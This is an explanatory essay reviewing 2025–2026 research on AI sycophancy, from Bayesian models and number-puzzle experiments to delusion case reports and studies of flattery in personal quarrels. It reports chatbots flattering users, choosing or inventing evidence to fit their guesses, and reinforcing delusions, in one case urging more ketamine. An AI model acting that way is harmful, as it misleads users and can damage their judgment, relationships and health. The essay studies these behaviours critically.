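To discount the assistant's praise correctly, Maya also needs a rough idea of how often it praises bad plans, which she can learn only by checking. People tend to check answers that surprise them and accept the ones they expected. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi 2026) shows how this habit could encourage flattery. The paper opens with two conversations about intermittent fasting. The assistant tells a user who expects good evidence for fasting that the evidence is encouraging, and it tells a user who expects a fad that skepticism is right. Because each answer matches what the user expected, neither user has much reason to check it.

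In this model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. A reliable source would often give answers far from what the user already believed. If users check every answer at the same rate, a company with a weaker assistant therefore does best by exaggerating, pushing answers away from the user's belief. But checks tend to expose a weaker assistant. Once users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than agreeable ones, the company's best policy moves some answers toward what the user already thinks, even though nobody rewards agreement itself. No pattern of checking makes plain honesty the best policy. The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that companies calculate in this way. Still, people who check only criticism will miss the errors that flatter them.

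### Evidence chosen to fit the guess

An assistant can make a user more certain through praise, which is crude, or by supplying true evidence that happens to fit what the user said. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, the psychologists Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as a sampling problem of this kind. An example with colored balls illustrates their proof.

A bag contains either 80% red balls and 20% blue, or the reverse. From what she has seen so far, a user thinks there is a 70% chance that the bag is mostly red, but it is mostly blue. An honest chatbot draws a ball from the real bag and shows it to her. A red ball would raise her belief in "mostly red" to 90%, and a blue one would lower it to 37%. Since most of the balls are blue, one draw lowers her belief to about 48% on average. More draws bring it close to zero.

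A sycophantic chatbot asks for a user's guess, then draws a ball from a bag that matches it. Batista and Griffiths assume that users state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, so of a hundred users who are 70% confident in "red", 70 say "red" and 30 say "blue". Of the hundred, 62 see a red ball and their confidence in "red" rises to 90%, while 38 see a blue ball and theirs falls to 37%. Average confidence stays at 70%.

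The general proof works the same way. Call the user's first observations *d*₀, any hypothesis *h*, and the chatbot's new piece of evidence *d*₁. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀) ÷ *Z*(*d*₁)

Here *Z*(*d*₁) is the sum of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀) over all the hypotheses, or how strongly she expected to see *d*₁. The chatbot picks its evidence to suit a guess *h\** that itself comes from her beliefs *p*(*h* | *d*₀). Across many users, then, each possible *d*₁ turns up with probability *Z*(*d*₁), just as often as they expected. To find the average new belief we multiply by *Z*(*d*₁) and add up over every possible *d*₁. The two *Z*s cancel, and because the probabilities *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) add up to 1, what remains is

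average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

On average, the evidence has moved nobody. The true state of the world appears nowhere in the calculation, since the chatbot never consulted it.

Each individual user, however, keeps receiving evidence that fits her guess and grows more confident in it. In the long run, about 70 of the hundred users become practically certain that the bag is mostly red and about 30 become practically certain that it is mostly blue, whichever bag is on the table. The proof does not assume that users are biased or engage in wishful thinking, only that they believe the evidence came from the world when it came from their own guesses.

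The exact standstill depends on the proof's assumption about how users state their guesses. If all hundred named their favorite, "red", the average belief would rise from 70% to about 80% after one draw, further from the truth. If the favorite happened to be right, the average would move toward the truth, but only by luck. Real people probably name their favorites more often than the proof assumes, so the average may well move toward the popular guess.

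Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people think first of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received a new sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. There were three rounds, so the chatbot supplied only two sequences after the opening one. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions:

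| Version of the chatbot | Which sequences it showed | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sequences that broke the guess but obeyed the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, under instructions to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sequences that fitted both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
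| Default | Its own choice, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot, yet their confidence fell the most. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences had just watched their guesses fail and had not found a better one, so it was reasonable for them to feel less sure.

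The gap between random and default sequences is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval: 13 to 34 percentage points), but it comes from an exploratory comparison that Batista and Griffiths had not preregistered. The preregistered comparisons of discovery rates provide weaker evidence. The confirming chatbot should have produced a clearly lower rate than the disconfirming one, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143). The default chatbot's rate was also lower than the disconfirming chatbot's, but only just significantly so (*p* = 0.043, one-sided).

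Dropout is another problem, because 16.1% of participants in the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the ones who felt lost, which could make the random group's results look better than they should, though probably not by enough to matter for discovery. If the same 16.1% had given no final guess, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still be about 25%.

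Batista and Griffiths also report that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one instructed to confirm. But for discovery, they counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and that margin is twice the default chatbot's discovery rate.

Users of the agreeable chatbot, which was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, found the rule twice as often as users of the default version. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the simple view that flattery causes the harm. With about a hundred people per group, the difference is some six discoveries and could be luck. But it suggests that compliments and selected evidence are separate things, and that the damage here came from the evidence. The default chatbot may not even have selected its evidence to please users. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as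 a request for verification, or choose examples that keep the conversation coherent.

The most important comparison here is with evidence chosen independently of the guess, and the experiment had no group working without a chatbot. It therefore gives good evidence that the default chatbot left people uninformed, but weaker evidence that it misled them, since a rise of 5.4 points on a hundred-point scale is small. A number puzzle that takes about five minutes and pays $1.10 also gives people little reason to defend or doubt a guess. Someone asking whether to leave a job would bring stronger beliefs, which might be harder to shift, but would probably also talk to the chatbot for more than three rounds.

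### Can an ideal reasoner spiral into error?

In a long conversation, each reply changes what the user says next, which changes the next reply. The number puzzle had little of this feedback. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. The model's user is "ideal" because she applies Bayes' rule without error. She wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it is.

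In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, which we can think of as headlines, and reports one. Each headline favors the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she voiced, even if it has to invent a headline. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief. Chandra and colleagues call it a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if she becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π.

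Each headline multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so a user needs twelve more headlines for the falsehood than for the truth to become 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), this should happen in just under 1% of conversations. The rate rises with π. It is already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reaches one half at π = 1, where the chatbot only echoes the user and the side she ends up on depends on how her early remarks happened to lean.

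A chatbot that made things up at random also misled some users, but fewer than the flattering chatbot did at every level of π above zero. False information does more damage when it agrees with the user's opinion.

#### A chatbot that never lies

Chandra and colleagues next considered a sycophant that reports only true headlines but chooses which ones to report. Fewer users spiraled, but the rate of spiraling still rose with π, and the increase was significant even at π = 0.1.

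With their numbers, a chatbot that picks a headline at random reports one supporting the falsehood 40% of the time. A chatbot that looks through two headlines for one that supports the falsehood finds it 64% of the time, because it fails only if both favor the truth (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). If the chatbot always selects headlines to please a user who thinks they are random, she tends to drift back toward the truth when she is less than about 71% sure of the falsehood, because she still voices the true opinion often enough to hear evidence for it. Above 71%, she tends to drift further into error, even though all the headlines are real.

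#### A user who knows

In the third version, the user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but doesn't know π, which she estimates as the conversation proceeds. Spirals became much rarer at every level of π. With a chatbot that could invent evidence, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range the rate declined, because very heavy flattery is easy to detect. When the sycophant stated only true facts, the rate was above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2 upward. For these informed users, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the lying one, probably because selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

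The effect therefore persists under either safeguard or both together, though it is much smaller. Mathematically, it has to be small for the informed user. Someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how a source produces its replies can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one in a hundred conversations, whatever the source does. Because the informed user is uncertain about π, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of π she considers possible, and she may do worse at some levels and better at others.

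Chandra and colleagues compare the position of a user who knows the AI flatters her to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result in economics about a prosecutor who can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows his method. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% probable. The prosecutor arranges an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent. The judge, knowing this, correctly puts the probability of guilt at 50% for each of the 60 and convicts them all. Like the flatterer, the prosecutor withholds the information that would separate the true cases from the false ones, without misleading the judge about the odds.

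The user in the first two versions is thus not quite *ideal*. She calculates perfectly but has a false belief about her source, and that belief causes most of the damage in the model. Even a chatbot that always flattered misled only half of the users who trusted it, and Chandra and colleagues report that users who start out more confident in the truth spiral less often. The simulations therefore do not support the claim in *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a popular article from the United Nations University, that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial skepticism.

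The value of π that fits real assistants is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues suggest a rough estimate of 50% to 70%, based on the SycEval test of factual rebuttals. But as Batista and Griffiths report, SycEval found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases and a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Giving in to a user who is right does not spread error, so the upper estimates of π are probably too high for this purpose.

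The model's most unrealistic feature is that the user hears only from the chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical treatment, includes how genuine a user's sources are among the factors that decide whether her opinion settles on the truth or on a delusion. The numbers from Chandra and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much outside evidence might be enough. If the chatbot always selects true headlines to please the user, but she also sees one headline picked at random for every reply, the tipping point rises from 71% to about 92%. With two random headlines per reply, the tipping point disappears, and even a user who is almost certain of the falsehood tends to drift back toward the truth. If the chatbot always invents what she wants to hear, she would need six random headlines per reply.

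These are small amounts of outside information, and most people get more from a newspaper and a few colleagues. The model is most concerning for questions on which a person consults only the assistant or has stopped listening to anyone else.

### Delusions

The model's worst outcome is named after real events. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy, but this did not stop him. When Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 cases of delusion after long chatbot conversations.

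Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The 70% figure uses a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarizing what the user has just said. The study had no comparison group of untroubled users, and many of the 19 came from a support group or had appeared in the press.

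*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examines influence between users and chatbots in chat logs involving delusions. A statistical model in which influence ran both ways fitted the messages significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This is some evidence for the loop that Chandra and colleagues assumed, though it comes from people who were already in serious trouble.

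Individual case reports seldom show how much the chatbot contributed to a patient's illness. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a woman with no earlier psychosis who began looking for an AI version of her dead brother. She had started using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep, and lack of sleep can itself bring on psychosis. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a case with fewer competing explanations. The patient was a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. Over eight weeks of intense conversation, he became convinced that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. He recovered and had a full-time job seven months after leaving the hospital. Even in this case, some of the heavy use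 may have been a symptom, since mania makes people sleep less and talk more.

Hospital records suggest that such cases are rare among people in psychiatric care. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one American medical center. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were having a first psychotic episode, but the researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. The true number could be much higher, because a case counted only if a clinician had recorded the chatbot use.

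OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure measures something different from Bergson and colleagues' own, although they say the two "converge". OpenAI's figure counts people who seem unwell while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 27 of every 100,000 people each year, so about 200,000 of 800 million users would fall ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, therefore present their account, in which sycophancy combines with mirrored language and highly personal content, as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

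This evidence doesn't show how much more certain an ordinary user becomes after a month of mild agreement from a chatbot. The delusion cases came to light because they ended badly, and nobody has published comparable logs from people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. Such logs would let researchers check whether the chatbots flattered users more in the conversations that went wrong.

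## Responsibility, friendship and the habit of correcting oneself

Maya will learn about the eighteen-hour day from her bookings sooner or later, even if the assistant doesn't tell her. Mistakes in how we treat people are harder to discover. Suppose Ruth is getting divorced, and her brother Daniel tells their parents before she does. Ruth then stops answering his calls. He can take her silence as a sign that he hurt her or that she is touchy, and he can't tell which from the silence alone.

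John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that whatever is respectable in people, morally and intellectually, comes from their ability to correct their errors through discussion and experience. Experience isn't enough by itself: "There must be discussion, to show how experience is to be interpreted." *Self-correction* in this sense means noticing and revising one's own errors of belief or conduct. Daniel has had the experience of his calls going unanswered, but he still needs somebody to tell him that the news was Ruth's to share.

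Mill also explained how people become good at correcting themselves. Someone whose judgment deserves trust has "kept his mind open to criticism of his opinions and conduct" and has learned from as much of the criticism as was just. Because some criticism is unjust, a person who gives in to all of it is no better at self-correction than a person who ignores all of it.

### The argument from missing objections

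The moral argument against validating assistants starts from how people find out that they have behaved badly:

1. People often don't realize that they have acted badly until someone objects.
2. If they take the objection seriously, they become more likely to apologize, make amends or change.
3. A validating assistant takes the place of someone who would have objected, or weakens an objection that they have already heard.
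4. So people who discuss their quarrels with such an assistant repair less of the damage they do.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends objections more broadly in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says that friction with other people feels bad but teaches us something, and that distorted feedback leaves us knowing less about how to get along with them. Myra Cheng similarly warns in an article from Stanford (2026) that AI makes friction very easy to avoid, and that people may lose the skill of handling uncomfortable situations.

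Perry is concerned with what people learn over years. If Daniel hears now that he shares other people's news too freely, he may keep the next secret. If he never hears it, he could go on hurting people without understanding why they avoid him. That is plausible, but nobody has followed AI users long enough to see whether their social skills decline. Friction also has no value in itself. Daniel would learn more from accurate criticism by someone he respects than from a colleague's sneer, which would only teach him to avoid the colleague.

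The claim that the assistant removes an objection is the weakest part of the argument. Ruth will be angry whatever Daniel's assistant says, so it can at most give him an explanation of her anger in which he did nothing wrong. A friend might have taken his side too, if he had asked one instead.

In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show a causal effect of affirming replies on people's intentions, but questions the human answers with which the models were compared. Meng's main complaint, quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, in which people also flatter each other.

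In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her coauthors say that the right standard of comparison depends on the role users give the AI, and that they often give it several at once. The researchers chose the judgments of outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because many people regard AI as a neutral outsider. Their results also held with the judgments of paid online workers. They call it an open question whether people close to the user would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

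Daniel loses much more if the assistant replaces his mother, who saw Ruth's face at the dinner table, than if it replaces an old friend who always backs him. Surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues suggest that AI is already replacing people in some conversations. Nearly a third of American teenagers say they have turned to an AI instead of humans for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one for relationship advice. The surveys don't show what advice they would have received from humans.

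### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether validation makes people less willing to repair a relationship. In two of the experiments, participants read one of four stories about a quarrel, adapted from Reddit posts, and imagined being the poster. In each case, the Reddit community had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read either a flattering reply, which said they were in the right, or a critical one, which agreed with the community. They wrote a message to the other person in the story, then rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior.

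In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot in a live, eight-turn conversation. To take part, they had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, which included leaving someone out and getting involved in someone else's business.

The table gives the results for people who received flattering replies, compared with people who received critical ones.

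| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | up 2.04 points (62%) | down 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | up 1.53 points (43%) | down 1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | up 1.04 points (25%) | down 0.49 points (10%) |

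The messages to the other person showed the same pattern. About 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. These messages were the closest the experiments came to measuring conduct, though the recipients were fictional and the analysis was exploratory. Nobody checked whether the people in the live chat later apologized to anyone.

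The effects were smallest for real quarrels, which makes sense. Someone who reads about a stranger's family for two minutes has little to go on except the story and the verdict, whereas Daniel has known Ruth all his life. The live chat is therefore the best guide to ordinary use. In it, participants' willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale after one conversation.

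A friendly tone made no measurable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant that sounds less friendly but still tells Daniel he was right would probably do as much damage. People who saw the reply labelled as human-written trusted it more and rated it higher than people who saw it labelled as AI-written, but flattery influenced both groups equally, so being wary of AI in general didn't protect people from it.

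*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a more explicit warning. In the study, 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. They saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning about sycophancy, or that warning with a statement of the social harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. This is evidence against the idea that users will discount flattery once they know about it. However, everyone in the study talked to the flattering chatbot, so its flattery may have had little influence for the warnings to reduce.

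In the second story experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that AI's apparent neutrality makes flattery more dangerous. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so they may have called it objective because it had convinced them.

The flattering replies made people less willing to apologize, but people rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source 6% to 9% more in the experiments on tone and live chat, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions.

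### What would people have thought without the chatbot?

The live experiment in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues has a serious weakness in its comparison group. The researchers set both chatbots' verdicts before the user typed anything. According to the methods section, they instructed the flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

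The experiment therefore compares flattery with condemnation. The published differences and percentages imply that the flattered group rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 and the condemned group at about 4.2. Without ratings from people who had talked to no chatbot, we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery raising the ratings and how much from condemnation lowering them. Both probably contributed. Since people tend to take their own side in a quarrel, a rating near 5 without any chatbot wouldn't be surprising, and in that case most of the gap would come from condemnation.

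The flattered groups averaged nearly the same in all three experiments, between about 5.1 and 5.3, while the criticized groups averaged about 3.3 and 3.6 in the two with imagined quarrels and 4.2 in the one with real quarrels. The experiments therefore differed mostly in how strongly people responded to criticism, and people seem to have resisted it more when the conduct was their own. This is only suggestive, because the quarrels also differed between the experiments.

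Conlon and Schwardmann make the same objection in a footnote, noting that the design doesn't identify the effect of talking to an AI relative to deciding without one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as quiet agreement. That is a fair reason to leave out neutral replies, but not to leave out a group with no chatbot. Without such a group, the paper's suggestion that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than no advice remains a guess.

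It's also unclear how many people in the live chat were at fault. In the stories, the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so if we accept that verdict, flattery made participants judge worse than they would have with a candid adviser. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants must have been in the right. For them, the flattering chatbot happened to be correct, and being less willing to apologize did no harm. The condemning chatbot might even have talked them into apologizing when they had done nothing wrong, in which case, by Mill's standard, they would have been learning from unjust criticism.

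The live chat shows that a chatbot's verdict can shift a person's view of their own quarrel by a full point in one conversation. That gives the chatbot's makers a good deal of responsibility, whether or not the verdict favours that person.

Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng, came closer to isolating the effect of flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Because language models tend to validate people even without instructions to do so, they ran the neutral replies through the model again to remove any remaining praise or agreement. In one preregistered study, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the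 other person's perspective.

This result should lower our confidence that flattery makes people morally worse in their quarrels, though it doesn't refute the earlier finding. Blaming the other person isn't the same as refusing to make amends, since Daniel could stop being annoyed with Ruth and still see no reason to call her. The neutral replies may also have sounded like agreement, as they did to participants in Cheng's research. A study that measured willingness to make amends and included a group with no chatbot could resolve most of this uncertainty.

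### Three weeks of agreement

The main research by Ibrahim and colleagues concerns a slower change, in how people regard their friends and families after repeated conversations with a flattering chatbot. Its five preregistered studies included 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations.

The first three studies explain why a flattering chatbot might compete with friends. When 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on, they said that care and validation mattered much more from someone close to them than from an AI, while they wanted information about equally from both. But when another 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot, the sycophantic version made them feel much more cared for and validated than the neutral one did, and gave them no more information. In the third study, 592 people talked to one of the chatbots and then thought about discussing the same problem with a friend,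 partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

The fourth study was a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and others used no chatbot. The conversations were about questionable personal choices the user had made or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help or neglecting sleep.

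People who used the sycophantic chatbot came closer than the neutral group to preferring it over friends and family for personal advice, with a gap 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70). Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

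The people without a chatbot don't help much in interpreting these two results, because they took surveys only at the beginning and end, while the questions about advice and satisfaction were in the chatbot users' weekly surveys. The trial therefore shows what three weeks of flattery did compared with three weeks of a careful, impartial chatbot, but it doesn't show that Daniel would enjoy his friends more if he deleted the app.

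People in the sycophantic group were no less intellectually humble than those in the neutral group, felt no more certain of their own views and spent no less time with other people, contrary to what critics of flattery would have predicted. They did feel more certain than users of the challenging chatbot, so a trial without the neutral group might have suggested that flattery makes people overconfident.

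One finding does support the moral argument. Users of the sycophantic chatbot reported a stronger intention to act on its advice, which a content analysis found to be more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. The flattering replies in Cheng's experiments also mentioned the other person's perspective less often. If people act on such advice, Ruth loses something even if Daniel's opinion of himself never changes.

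Lower satisfaction with other people is less clearly a harm. The statistical analysis links it to a smaller gap between how well people felt understood by the humans around them and by the chatbot. The humans led by 0.56 points in the neutral group but by only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. A chatbot that always seems to understand may make a distracted husband look worse to his wife. She may have learned that he really is a poor listener, but the comparison is unfair because the chatbot never has a bad day at work, has no opinion of its own to defend and doesn't need her to listen in return. Lower satisfaction that comes from this comparison is a small loss, and it becomes a moral one if she starts to treat him worse. The trial found no sign that people were withdrawing from each other after three weeks.

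In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose the one they would most want to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So at least some of them didn't mistake flattery for good advice. They wanted company more than advice, which raises the question of whether a flatterer can be good company.

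### Friendship, recognition and self-knowledge

Eisikovits and Turner, the philosophers who called sycophancy an artificial vice, think a sycophantic AI can't be a true friend. In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, they start from Aristotle, for whom the best kind of friendship, the friendship of virtue, depends on trust and equality. We can't trust a sycophant because he doesn't tell us the truth, and he isn't on an equal footing with us because he says only what we want to hear.

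This is a good argument that a sycophantic chatbot isn't a friend in Aristotle's highest sense, but it doesn't show that using one is harmful. Aristotle also recognized friendships based on usefulness and on pleasure, and most of us have many of both. Daniel's barber agrees with everything Daniel says about football, and this harms nobody. Inequality also doesn't explain what is bad about flattery, because a perfectly candid chatbot wouldn't be Daniel's equal either. It has no secrets he could keep and no sister he could be kind to. If equality is essential to friendship, the argument counts against befriending any present chatbot, however honest.

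Santa Clara University's *The Flip Side of Interacting for Too Long with a Chatbot* quotes the philosopher Michael Meyer, who describes a true friend as a "second self" and a mirror in which we can come to see and become our better selves. A friend can do this only if what she says about us depends on what we are like, and a flatterer's praise doesn't.

Eisikovits and Turner also claim that sycophantic chatbots teach bad habits for human relationships, which are full of disagreement and boredom. This would be a harm, and the three-week trial slightly supports the claim, since people who got used to the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with human contact. But the trial measured feelings, and habits would show in how people act when a friend disagrees with them.

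#### Praise from someone who always praises

A second argument concerns the value of recognition, which seems to depend on its coming from a person who could have withheld it. Eisikovits and Turner write that people who deal with a sycophant never quite know whether the praise is sincere. They start to wonder whether their jokes can really be that funny, and the doubt spoils the conversation. An older version of this thought appears in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), where a master who has forced a servant to acknowledge him finds the acknowledgment unsatisfying because it comes from someone he doesn't regard as an equal.

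This is true of some recognition but not all. A mother who loves her son whatever he does gives him something valuable because he can rely on it. Appraisal, however, loses its value through repetition. If she calls every one of his drawings brilliant, he learns nothing about his drawing, but he still learns that she is on his side. A defender of AI companions could say that a flattering chatbot offers this kind of acceptance, and that Eisikovits and Turner are judging it as if it offered appraisal.

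The defense fails for a different reason. The mother's acceptance means something because it comes with commitments, such as driving to the hospital at three in the morning. A chatbot's acceptance commits it to nothing, and the company behind it may withdraw the model next month, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. People can still find the chatbot's words comforting, but they would be mistaken to rely on them as they would on the mother's.

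Some evidence counts against the claim about doubt, at least as a description of what users feel. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt *more* understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Feeling understood was the only measure taken after each session that rose over time. If constant agreement breeds suspicion, three weeks wasn't long enough for it to appear. The argument is also awkward because a user who doubts the praise has begun to discount it, so the doubt protects him.

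#### Faults that only others can see

Eisikovits and Turner add that constant praise damages people's ability to identify their own weaknesses and blind spots. This is the most persuasive of their arguments and the closest to Mill. By definition, people can't find their own blind spots by looking harder. Daniel thinks of himself as an open person, and his indiscretion feels to him like openness. He can learn otherwise only from people who have been affected by it or have seen it.

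The evidence so far is mixed. In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't rate themselves more favorably against the average person than those who used the neutral one. They did rate themselves slightly more favorably against particular people in their lives, but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Together with the unchanged humility scores, these results suggest that a few weeks of flattery don't make people generally conceited.

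But Daniel could stay generally modest about himself and still be wrong about Ruth. Broad questions about self-esteem or humility would miss this error. Researchers could test for it better by asking a user and his friends what his faults are, and seeing whether their lists become more or less alike after he has spent months with a flattering assistant.

### People with nobody else to ask

All of these arguments assume that the user could have had a better conversation with someone else, but many people couldn't. A widower who has moved to a city where he knows nobody has no candid friend to turn to instead of a chatbot. A few kind words from a machine will often leave him no worse off than silence, and may well be better. In the letter that Simanaitis quotes, Meng similarly warns that less sycophantic systems may also seem less empathetic, and that vulnerable people need a balance of support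 and disagreement.

Some people blame themselves too much. A woman whose former husband spent ten years telling her that everything was her fault may need to hear that it wasn't, and an assistant that tells her so may be both kind and correct. If validation makes people less willing to apologize, it could help her stop apologizing for things she never did. But her former husband can describe the same marriage to the same assistant and receive the same comfort.

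Research gives only limited support to validation as a treatment for loneliness. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, but over the three weeks it did no more for their emotional well-being than the neutral or the challenging one. Its main effects also didn't depend on how strong a person's social network was, so the trial found no sign that flattery is especially harmful or helpful to people with few friends. But volunteers in an online study may include few people as isolated as the widower.

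*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or voice. Some groups had to discuss personal matters, others had to avoid them, and the rest could talk about anything. Emotional support from the AI was better only when participants had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. The trial didn't test flattery, but its result favors keeping such support available to people who seek it and counts against assistants that push emotional conversation on people who came for help with a spreadsheet.

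An assistant can keep the widower company without endorsing anything he has done. The difference matters when he quarrels with someone. Suppose he missed his grandson's birthday and told his daughter, the one person who still phones him, not to make a fuss, and they have now fallen out. An assistant that assures him he did nothing wrong may spare him a bad evening. But he has fewer relationships to lose than Daniel, and probably nobody else will suggest that he call her.

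## Whether flattering AI drives citizens' opinions apart

Joan and Pete disagree about whether their state should raise its minimum wage. On a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favor), Joan is at 6 and Pete is at 3. Each asks an AI assistant about it and mentions what they already think. If the assistant tells each of them that they are right, we might expect their opinions to move further apart.

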